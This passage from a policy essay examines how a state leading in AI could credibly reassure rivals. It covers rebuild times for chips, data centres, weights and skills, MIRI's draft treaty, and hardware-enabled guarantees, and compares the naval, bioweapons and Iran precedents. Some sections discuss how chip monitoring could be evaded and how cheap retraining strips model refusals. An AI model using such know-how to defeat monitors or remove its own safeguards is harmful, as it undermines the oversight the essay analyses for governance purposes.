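A rival that learned how to set off an automatic penalty could also use it for blackmail, demanding concessions in return for leaving it alone. AI agents that carry out commitments could respond to complicated conditions that an ordinary contract would struggle to cover, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they could also leave people with no way to intervene when the stakes are high, and make extortion and brinkmanship easier.

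Finally, the leader could build new AI systems not connected to the mechanism. Patell and Guest point out that the expense would discourage this to some extent. They also suggest that the penalty could apply to any attempt to build such systems. But these attempts are much harder to detect than a military strike and much easier to confuse with ordinary research, so false alarms would then be more likely.

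## What an AI leader could give up, and how fast it could rebuild

Besides putting its chips at risk, a leading state could give up some of what it needs to build powerful AI: chips, data centres and their electricity, the weights of trained models, algorithms, or skilled people. A rival is fully protected only if rebuilding takes longer than the rival needs to notice and respond. Rebuild times range from zero to a decade or more, and several are guesses.

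### Chips

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same power. The world had more than 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

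A state could scrap its chips while foreign inspectors watched, but it might soon replace them. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, buyers acquire as much capacity in the next seven months as they own today, so a state that scrapped all its chips and kept buying its usual share would recover its original capacity in about seven months. More recently, in October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months, which suggests that rebuilding would take about nine months.

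A single supplier can deliver a lot of computing power in that time. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That was more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

Restricting only the leading AI companies would remove even less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power is probably used outside these companies, and OpenAI's fleet was only about 11 per cent of the world total. A government that shut down its leading developers could take over other companies' chips as soon as it changed its mind.

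To slow rebuilding, a state would also have to give up its supply of new chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print these processors' finest patterns. The United States could not shut down this supply chain alone, but it could promise not to build a complete one of its own.

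Outsiders could fairly easily check a promise to close chip plants. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity records to confirm that a plant has shut, and watching for new construction.

Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild. They give no calculation, so this figure is a guess. AI might shorten the time by speeding up chip design. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) examines design-software companies' claims of tenfold and even fiftyfold gains on particular tasks, and finds that none measures the time needed for a whole chip. If design and checking took half of a project and AI made them ten times faster, the project would be only 45 per cent shorter, because manufacturing would take as long as before.

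### Data centres and electricity

Large data centres are easy to detect because of their size and power use. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The table uses that ratio to estimate how much power sites of different sizes would need, and also gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard they would be to find.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Electricity needed | How hard it would be to find |
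|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110 megawatts | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 11 megawatts | Intelligence services could probably find it |
| 1,000 | 1.1 megawatts | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Under 0.11 megawatts, the amount about 90 American homes use | May be quite difficult |

More efficient chips would need less power, which would make a site of any given computing capacity easier to hide.

A state could dismantle its data centres or disconnect them from the grid. The fastest build of a large data centre so far took around four months, but replacing many at once would also require enough builders, equipment and grid capacity. OpenAI's capacity grew by 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, while the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in total by January 2026. A national rebuild might take one to three years, though this is a guess.

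### Model weights

A developer can delete a model's weights but cannot prove that it kept no copy, because the weights fit on ordinary storage drives. By contrast, nobody can take back weights that have been published.

Deleting a model would not long delay a developer that still had its chips, data and staff. Epoch AI estimates that a company with a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time.

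In under seven hours, a tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do as much computing as it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. That training took about 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform, according to the 2026 conference version of the MIRI paper by Scher and colleagues. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The estimate uses its researchers' assumption that an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in practice.

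Real training takes longer, because developers have to prepare data, recover from failures and refine the model afterwards. Weeks or months is a reasonable guess for rebuilding a deleted model.

### Algorithms and the people who know them

A state can stop its researchers from looking for better algorithms, but it cannot make them forget the ones they know. Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year.

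They calculate that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the number of operations needed kept falling threefold a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in eight months after one year of progress, in under three months after two years, and in under one month after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate. A state's rebuild time can therefore shrink even if it buys no more chips.

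Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the papers and announcements of six leading AI developers. They raised this to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such lists. Perhaps only hundreds of people have critical skills. But around a million people work for the most important chip companies, and millions more know the basics of AI.

A government could stop funding this work, ban some of it, and let foreign inspectors interview researchers and track where they work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs, is a precedent. If the researchers stayed in the country, the government could rehire them within months, although that is a guess. Rehiring them might take much longer if they had spent ten years in other work.

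### Rebuild times compared

| Input | Can a state give it up? | How could outsiders check? | Time to rebuild | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, if suppliers keep selling | Yes | Watch their destruction and track new sales | 7 to 9 months | Calculated from growth in chip capacity and sales |
| Chips and the plants that make them | Only with the countries that host the supply chain | Satellite images, electricity records, inspections | A decade or more | Guess by Scher and colleagues |
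| Data centres and electricity | Yes | Satellite images, power use | About 4 months for one large site; 1 to 3 years for a country | Fastest known case; national figure is a guess |
| Model weights | Yes, but it cannot prove that no copy remains | No reliable way | None if a copy remains; otherwise weeks or months | Guess, assuming the chips remain |
| Algorithms | No, though it can restrict new research | Interviews, whistleblowers, inspectors in research organisations | None for known methods | Researchers still know them |
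| Skilled people | It can only move them to other work | Interviews, employment records | Months | Guess |

A state that gave up several of these could rebuild most of them at the same time, so the slowest would largely determine how long recovery took. Retraining deleted models is an exception, since it would have to wait for chips. A state that scrapped its chips and weights but could still buy new chips might recover in about a year. Rivals that needed 15 months to notice and respond, as in the earlier example, would then be too late.

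### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement in November 2025 to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they fear could cause human extinction. Although they did not write it to reassure a weaker state, a leader that accepted it would give up much of what might bring a decisive advantage. The 2026 version lists the loss of the American lead among the agreement's drawbacks.

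The United States and China would lead the agreement together, and each could veto decisions. Its limits on training would depend on the number of operations:

- Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model above 10²³.
- Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance and use only approved techniques. They would also need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
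- Smaller runs would need no permission.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ is about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 required. Developers could keep using existing models above it, so a leader would not lose the abilities it had when the agreement began.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to a declared site, where inspectors could monitor the chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to comply. Governments would also track newly made chips and could limit annual production to stop any country from stockpiling.

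The rules on research cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which only to monitor. Scher and colleagues consider these limits necessary because better algorithms would otherwise let developers do ever more with the computing the agreement allows. They describe many of the numbers in their draft as best guesses that would need further study.

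The main weakness, from a worried rival's point of view, is that the chips would still exist. A tenth of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the ceiling, in about a week. Nobody knows how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence from there, so the rival would have to assume that it might have little time to respond. Inspectors at the sites would help, as would technology that let either country's representatives insist on switching chips off.

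Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and concluded that the longer warning time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI. A rival that mainly feared domination might disagree, although it would have to scrap its own chips too.

### Hardware that keeps states in balance

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes using devices inside AI chips to reassure states about one another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes such a device as a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that can verify how the chip is used and block uses that break a set of rules. Either the chip's owner or a group of states acting together could have the power to change the rules.

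Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise that the devices might support. One is a balance-of-power guarantee, under which no state could get too far ahead. The states might limit the size of training runs, cap each country's total computing power, or share their best models. They might also give each other a veto, so that each side could disable much of the other's computing power by withholding an operating licence. The weaker side would rarely need to use its veto, but having one would help it negotiate.

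Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader could stay ahead but would promise not to build technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons.

A leader would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee, because it could keep most of the benefits of its AI. A balance could require it to give up far more. In the earlier example, a leader with seven times its rival's computing power would have to switch off 71 per cent of it to reduce the lead to two to one. But the weaker state has a strong reason to insist on a balance, because nobody can list in advance every invention that might threaten its deterrent. By the time such an invention appeared, the weaker state would be too far behind to bargain effectively. This is Powell's commitment problem again, since the weaker state has the most leverage at the beginning.

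Hardware rules would be harder to abandon than a written promise, because no state could change them alone. A state with its own chip industry could leave by making chips without the devices, but its rivals would see this and have time to react.

However, Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to make these devices able to withstand tampering by a capable government, and early versions may be less secure. Chips already in use would also lack them. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips would make up only 9 per cent of the total in two years, but they would still amount to more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

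A security flaw could also make the system work against the weaker state. Aarne and Petrie describe a government that secretly finds a way to unlock many chips and then refuses to approve a repair, which would leave that government the only one not bound by the rules.

### Giving up particular abilities

A leader could instead keep its chips and its lead but ensure that its AI systems could not help to attack other states (a capability guarantee) or would not (a propensity guarantee), as Patell and Guest propose. A capability guarantee would require continuing work, because dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general improvements in AI. Developers would have to find and remove them each time.

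For a propensity guarantee, American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want their AI systems to behave. Patell and Guest think this would be a useful signal even if the government could get around it. The specifications would amount to a guarantee only if every American system always followed them, which developers cannot yet ensure.

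This approach would require the leader to give up the least, but it depends the most on solving four problems that also affect the MIRI draft and the hardware rules.

### Showing that something does not exist

A rival would have to be sure that the AI systems it knew about lacked the forbidden abilities, and that the leader had no other systems. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking the second point. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy, and that inspections have worked under these conditions in the past.

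That is plausible for a project that needs an enormous data centre of its own. It is less convincing if the project uses ordinary commercial chips, because inspectors would have to know what each chip was doing. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than running a finished model. Better methods of training over slow connections would defeat this safeguard, which is one reason their draft restricts research on such methods.

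*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than only watching data centres, because states could build secret sites or spread training across several. Fewer than 20 plants make the relevant chips, but the count would have to be very accurate. *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI text, reports that companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's public data on large sites covered 5.2 million of them. Intelligence services can do better, but if they lost track of only 5 per cent, the missing million H100-equivalents would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

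The cost of inspections affects how long an agreement can last. In Gan's example, halving that cost would keep cooperation workable for 31.8 months instead of 18.9, and doubling it would rule out a pause from the start. Inspections can also expose military and commercial secrets, so a government might refuse them even if it were complying with the agreement.

### Refusals that retraining removes

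A model's owner can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing a type of request, so a single inspection would not be enough. A rival would need to check the model repeatedly, or be sure that nobody could alter it. Patell and Guest cite evidence from 2023 and 2024 that such retraining is cheap.

The limits in MIRI's draft would probably not prevent such retraining, because they allow anyone to do up to 10²² operations, about a week's work for 16 H100s, without permission. This is a smaller problem for the draft than for a propensity guarantee, since the draft does not depend on models refusing anything.

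Hardware devices are a better solution. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these devices could let other states run a model without being able to copy its weights or remove its safeguards. They might protect a government's own models in the same way, if the government did not control the devices.

A refusal also works only if the system understands what it is being asked to do. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. A more advanced AI might understand the difference between attack and defence, but states could still disagree about which is which. One government might call a strike on its enemy's missiles defensive, while the enemy would see it as the start of a war.

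### Ordinary research that leads to weapons

A leader's AI could also strengthen its military through ordinary research. For example, better sensors for studying the ocean might help a navy find submarines that carry some of the nuclear weapons a weaker state relies on for retaliation.

MIRI's draft would leave much of this work alone. It allows AI research for particular uses, such as drug discovery and materials science, as long as the research does not advance general abilities. Developers could continue to run existing models, so countries could keep using the AI they already had, but the draft would stop AI from becoming much better at such research.

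Aarne and Petrie think that checking for unexpected weapons would eventually require monitoring a country's entire research system. They say this might become closer to feasible if AI did most research on chips with the devices, but it would still be very intrusive.

Rivals could watch weapons production instead. If turning a discovery into military power required a large build-up of drones, for example, other states could probably see the build-up without inspecting any AI. They would get much less warning of a cyberattack or an influence operation, which might need no new equipment.

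### A limited system that helps build an unlimited one

A leader might honestly restrict one AI system and then use it to design a more powerful successor without the restriction. To prevent this, Patell and Guest suggest making each system refuse to help build a successor unless that successor has the same restriction and the same refusal rule.

The rule would have to survive every generation of AI systems. If each system passed it on with 95 per cent reliability, the chance of it surviving ten generations would be about 60 per cent. People could also build a successor themselves, or with the help of an AI that never had the rule.

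A rule that nobody could remove from an AI system would also create dangers. Safety researchers want to be able to change a system's goals if they find that something has gone wrong, and such a rule would interfere with this. A government could use the same method to make harmful goals permanent.

Limits on computing slow the process but don't stop it. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could obey a cap on training and still run many copies of its existing AI to look for better algorithms. The state with more chips could run more copies, so its lead might keep growing. A cap on total computing power would reduce this advantage.

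MIRI's draft addresses the problem most directly, because it would have governments ban large training runs and research into better general-purpose AI, whoever did the work. Inspectors would still have to check what existing models were doing, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder than spotting the training of a new one. They thought this was manageable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research very much. That judgement is now more than a year old, and models trained since then would be available from the day an agreement began.

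## Three limits that states accepted and what became of them

Estimates of how long a state would take to rebuild its AI capability are mostly guesses, because no state has yet given up chips or data centres to reassure a rival. But states have accepted limits on weapons, and historians know how long those limits lasted. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to cap their fleets and scrap many battleships. In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons, and in 2015 Iran agreed to dismantle most of its equipment for enriching uranium. Each time, governments got rid of something physical and also made promises that only the fear of consequences would enforce.

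None of these states had a decisive advantage. The United States came closest in its dealings with Iran, because it could bomb and impoverish Iran without risking its own survival, but it still had to deal with Russia, China and its own allies. The three cases therefore cannot show whether a commitment would hold if nobody could resist the state that made it. They are better evidence of how quickly states reverse their limits and whether rivals believe in them.

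### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had large new warships planned or under construction. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by listing the ships he wanted each country to scrap: 30 American, 23 British and 17 Japanese, some of which existed only as plans. If the other powers refused, President Warren Harding meant to tell them, "God damn you, it's a race!", according to a 2010 history from the U.S. Naval Institute.

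The United States could probably have won that race. Japan's economy was only 18 per cent the size of America's, according to the Naval Gazing blog post *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), yet the treaty let Japan have 60 per cent as much battleship tonnage. The richer state agreed to stop well short of the lead it could have bought, much as a balance-of-power guarantee would require of a leader in AI. It gave up less than these figures suggest, because disarmament was popular and some senators already wanted to spend less on battleships.

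The treaty listed by name the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that each country could keep (*Foreign Relations of the United States*, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The table covers the three largest navies.

| Country | Capital ships it could keep at first | Their total tonnage | Long-term cap | Cap on aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
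| Britain | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |

The treaty came into force in August 1923. Within six months, each country had to strip the ships on its scrapping list of their guns, ammunition and aiming equipment, along with either their side armour or their engines. Within 18 months it had to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. All the governments complied. A country at war could suspend most of its obligations, but even then it could not turn a ship marked for scrapping back into a warship.

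Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which it thought it needed to win a war in the western Pacific. It settled for 60 per cent because the United States and Britain agreed not to build or strengthen bases across much of that ocean. The Americans could not fortify Guam or the Philippines, and the British could not add to their defences in Hong Kong. Hawaii was exempt, and so was Singapore, which lies just west of the area the British restrictions covered. An American fleet crossing the Pacific would be weaker without bases on the way, so the ban reassured Japan about the war it feared most, one near its own shores. The ban was also fairly easy to check, since a naval base takes years to build and is hard to hide.

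### What the naval treaty only discouraged

Only the likely reaction of other countries stopped a government from building new battleships. The treaty banned new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions, and a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the ban to the end of 1936. There were no inspectors, so each navy reported the size of its own ships, and Japan exceeded the tonnage limits on some of them. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide about 30 per cent extra weight by misreporting how deep a ship sat in the water.

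The navies also built more cruisers, destroyers, submarines and aircraft, because the treaty did not limit their total numbers. Kuehn (2023), in *Lying to Ourselves*, finds that by 1930 Japan had almost 80 per cent as many cruisers as the United States and about as many submarines, active destroyers and aircraft. Japan's gains in these weapons therefore matched part of the advantage that America had given up in battleships, partly because Congress and successive presidents were slow to pay for new ships.

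A country could lawfully leave the treaty at the end of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice. The treaty would then lapse for everyone, so a country that left would face an arms race. When Japan gave notice in December 1934, Hull (1934) expressed regret in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

### How Japan undid the naval limits

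In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito assured the Americans that Japan had no intention of "naval aggrandisement". But during 1934 and 1935, Japanese designers drew up 24 versions of a battleship that would have exceeded the treaty's 35,000-ton limit, at between 49,000 and 68,000 tons, according to the reference site Navypedia.

The design was ready in March 1937, and the shipyard laid down the first of the new ships, the *Yamato*, later that year. According to Passengers in History's *Yamato IJNS*, the ship entered service a week after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Japan had taken seven years from giving notice, and about four from laying the keel, to add one new battleship to its fleet.

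That gave rivals ample time to respond, but they lacked some of the information they needed. According to a passage reproduced by NavWeaps, a site on naval weapons, American intelligence officers did not have a good idea of the size of the *Yamato* class until early 1944. Japan's open notice of withdrawal was a much better warning than anything the spies found. Without the requirement to give notice, Japan might have gained several years before the Americans were sure that it had abandoned the limits.

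In 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships over eight years, which would bring the fleet closer to the treaty limits. In 1940 Congress ordered a fleet several times the size of Japan's, due in 1943. With its shipyards, steel and money, the United States needed about three years to gain the sort of lead it had agreed in 1922 not to seek.

Japan attacked before that fleet was ready. The timing fits a preventive war, although an embargo on Japan's fuel supplies also pushed its leaders towards fighting. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet, had told the prime minister in 1940 that he could fight hard for six months but had no confidence in a war lasting two or three years.

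### Whether the naval powers believed each other

Two days before Japan gave notice, the American ambassador in Tokyo wrote in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1934) that Japanese naval policy assumed the United States would never build up to its treaty limits. He also guessed that Japan would "under no circumstances" start an arms race. The army and navy already took about 47 per cent of the national budget, and the government's debt was nearly as large as a year's national income. Grew expected Japan to offer a compromise once the Americans had built their ships.

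In 1930 Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, argued that Japan could not win an arms race, and he got the London naval treaty approved over his admirals' objections. A gunman shot him weeks later, and he died of his wounds. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the growing opposition to arms limits inside the navy. By the mid-1930s, the treaty's opponents had driven its supporters out of influential posts, and few politicians dared resist them after a series of assassinations and plots.

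The threatened penalty was at least as heavy in 1934 as in 1922, since Japan was still much poorer than the United States. The threat failed because people who cared less about the penalty had come to power, which is the change of intentions that a rival has to fear. The scrapped battleships stayed scrapped whoever governed, but a new government could build replacements once it stopped obeying the treaty's ban on new ships.

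The ban on Pacific bases had a longer effect than its negotiators intended. It lapsed at the end of 1936, but the US House of Representatives refused money to improve Guam's harbour in 1939, and Japan captured the island within days of Pearl Harbor. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Later historians have noted that the lack of bases also pushed American admirals to develop longer-range ships and better ways to fight across an ocean, which helped them to win. Both readings may be right, but Morison's doesn't explain why the United States chose not to fortify Guam in the five years after the ban lapsed.

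### The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, without requiring other countries to do anything in return. He extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970.

The weapons he gave up included anthrax and tularemia bacteria, which kill, and several agents meant to make enemy soldiers too ill to fight, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. After 25 years of work, the army had loaded large volumes into bomblets and spray tanks and stored them in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

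However, the United States did not think it needed these weapons. A six-month National Security Council review had concluded that they gave the country no compelling military advantage, and it still had thousands of nuclear warheads. A rival could therefore have read the announcement as a sensible saving that showed little about American intentions. The decision is also weak evidence that a state would give up the weapon that makes it dominant.

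The army destroyed the stocks between 1971 and early 1973, and the government turned part of the main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, into a cancer research centre. According to the National Defense University, the agents had a limited shelf life. Maintaining an arsenal required a factory that could keep replacing them, so giving up the production plant at Pine Bluff mattered more in the long run than destroying the stocks.

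The scientists still knew how to make the weapons, and some kept working with the same organisms in research on vaccines and detectors. There is no good evidence that the United States ever rebuilt its arsenal. Doing so would probably have taken much less than 25 years, but nobody outside the government could have said how much less.

Nothing outside the United States enforced the promise not to start again. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and the Soviet Union had a veto. Even inside the American government, not everyone obeyed Nixon's order. In 1975 a Senate committee heard that a scientist at the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin.

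### What Moscow believed

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed infected meat. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the true cause in 1992.

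The best-known witness to Soviet thinking is Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. He has said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were still making biological weapons in secret. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited the old American sites with a Soviet delegation and found that production there had stopped long before. If he is right, Soviet officials believed for more than 20 years that a real removal of capability was a trick.

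The United States may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat and historian, has argued that American intelligence agencies used double agents to persuade Moscow that a secret US weapons programme was continuing. In his view, this deception may have helped justify the Soviet build-up.

Alibek's testimony needs some caution, because he had spent his career making such weapons and had reason to describe the work as self-defence. Soviet leaders might have expanded the programme even if they had believed Nixon, since a secret weapon is more useful when the other side has none. It is hard to tell from the historical record whether they were defending themselves or seeking an advantage. Either way, the American step failed to stop the Soviet programme, though the convention helped make the weapons illegal for nearly everyone else.

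Foreign inspectors at Pine Bluff in 1972 would have removed one of the explanations. The United States could have invited them at little risk, because it had no production left to hide. But they would have struggled to prove that no other plant existed.

Soviet disbelief did the United States relatively little harm, because nuclear deterrence kept either side from attacking over biological weapons. A state with the same disbelief might act more dangerously if it expected to lose its deterrent to a rival's AI.

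### The Iran nuclear deal of 2015

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power stations need no more than 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions.

The deal combined both kinds of commitment. One side did most of the physical removal, while the other made a promise it could reverse. It is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this history, though an imperfect one, because the two sides also differed enormously in power.

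| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | Nearly 20,000 | 6,104, for ten years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 300 kilograms, for 15 years |
| Highest level of enrichment | 20 per cent, until early 2014 | 3.67 per cent, for 15 years |
| Breakout time, by American estimates | 2 to 3 months | At least 12 months |

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer, perhaps many months, so the 12 months measured only how much warning other governments would have before the country had the uranium.

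Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015. The following month, technicians removed the core vessel from its unfinished reactor at Arak and filled the vessel with concrete. The reactor could have produced plutonium for weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, confirmed both steps before sanctions relief began.

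Some of these steps were harder to reverse than others. Iran stored its surplus centrifuges at home under inspectors' seals and could have reinstalled many of them within months. Replacing the exported uranium required enriching a new stock. The reactor needed a new vessel, and Iran had agreed to a design that would produce much less plutonium.

### How Washington and Tehran left the deal

The United States could undo its side of the bargain without rebuilding anything. The sanctions laws stayed on the books, and the president suspended them through waivers that he had to keep renewing. The Senate never approved the deal as a treaty, so a new president could end American participation without Congress.

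Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, when inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire too soon and did not cover missiles. By 5 November the United States had restored all the sanctions it had lifted under the deal.

European governments were best placed to punish the United States for this, and they tried to do so, or at least to protect Iran from the effects. The European Union forbade its companies to comply with the American sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany set up a separate payment channel for trade. But European companies depended too much on the United States, and few large firms would risk losing access to American customers and banks. The French oil company Total abandoned a gas project in Iran, and the payment channel carried almost no trade before it closed in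 2023.

Iran kept to its limits for another year and then left them one at a time.

| Date | Iranian step |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Announces that it will stop observing the limits on its stocks |
| July 2019 | Passes 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and enriches above 3.67 per cent |
| September 2019 | Abandons limits on research and begins running more advanced centrifuges |
| November 2019 | Restarts enrichment at Fordow, a plant built under a mountain |
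| January 2020 | Stops observing any limit on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 per cent |
| February 2021 | Ends the extra inspections it had accepted in 2015 |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade |

In January 2021, Antony Blinken, soon to be the American secretary of state, put the breakout time at three or four months. Iran had thus taken roughly a year and a half from its first breach to return nearly to where it had been before the deal, while Washington had restored its sanctions in six months. In February 2023, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the breakout time was about 12 days.

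The comparison overstates how well physical limits hold a country back. Iran moved slowly on purpose, because it hoped Europe would offer compensation, wanted each step to put pressure on the other side, and had good reason to avoid provoking an attack. The limits did mean that if Iran had rushed for a bomb in 2018, it would have needed about a year to make the material, and inspectors would probably have seen it start.

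Iran also learned from running its advanced centrifuges, and no agreement could erase that knowledge. When governments discussed reviving the deal in 2022, American officials expected that restoring the original limits would result in a breakout time of well under a year.

### Whether the parties to the deal believed each other

Iran's opponents did not have to trust its intentions while inspectors could count its centrifuges and weigh its uranium, but they worried about the future. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that Iran would wait for the limits to expire and then build as many centrifuges as it liked. The limits reassured other governments while they lasted, but gave much less reassurance to anyone planning for the 2030s.

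Iranian leaders and foreign businesses both had to judge a promise that an American election could undo. The businesses' behaviour is better evidence of belief than official statements. Large European banks mostly stayed out of Iran after 2016, even though the relevant sanctions had been lifted, partly because they feared the sanctions would come back. Because businesses doubted the promise, Iran gained less from the deal than its negotiators had expected, even before Washington broke it.

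### The return of UN sanctions and the situation in late 2026

The agreement also provided for the automatic return of UN sanctions described earlier. When the United States tried to trigger it in August 2020, nearly every other member replied that it had lost that right by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany, which had not left, started the procedure on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, 30 days after the procedure began.

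The mechanism worked as intended, since neither Russia nor China could veto the penalty. But Russia, China and Iran all rejected its legal force, so much of its effect depended on governments that did not want to apply it. The penalty also came more than six years after Iran's first breach, and only weeks before the power to restore the sanctions was due to expire. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the sanctions did not persuade Tehran to readmit inspectors.

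The bombing removed capability without Iran's agreement. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the country's other enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. A new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November 2026 that IAEA head Rafael Grossi had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites.

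Inspectors have not been able to establish what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors last entered the country in September 2026, to visit the Bushehr power station, and have had no access to the bombed sites. In the same month, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

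Inspectors have never visited the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the June 2025 war. The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Tehran says inspections cannot resume until American threats end. On 19 November, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding that Iran restore access.

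In early 2016 Iran had about 5,000 centrifuges running under inspection, and its rivals knew where they were and how much uranium they had produced. In late 2026 its known plants are in ruins, but its rivals cannot say where its most dangerous material is, so they have less information for estimating its breakout time than they did in 2016.

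## Staying vulnerable on purpose

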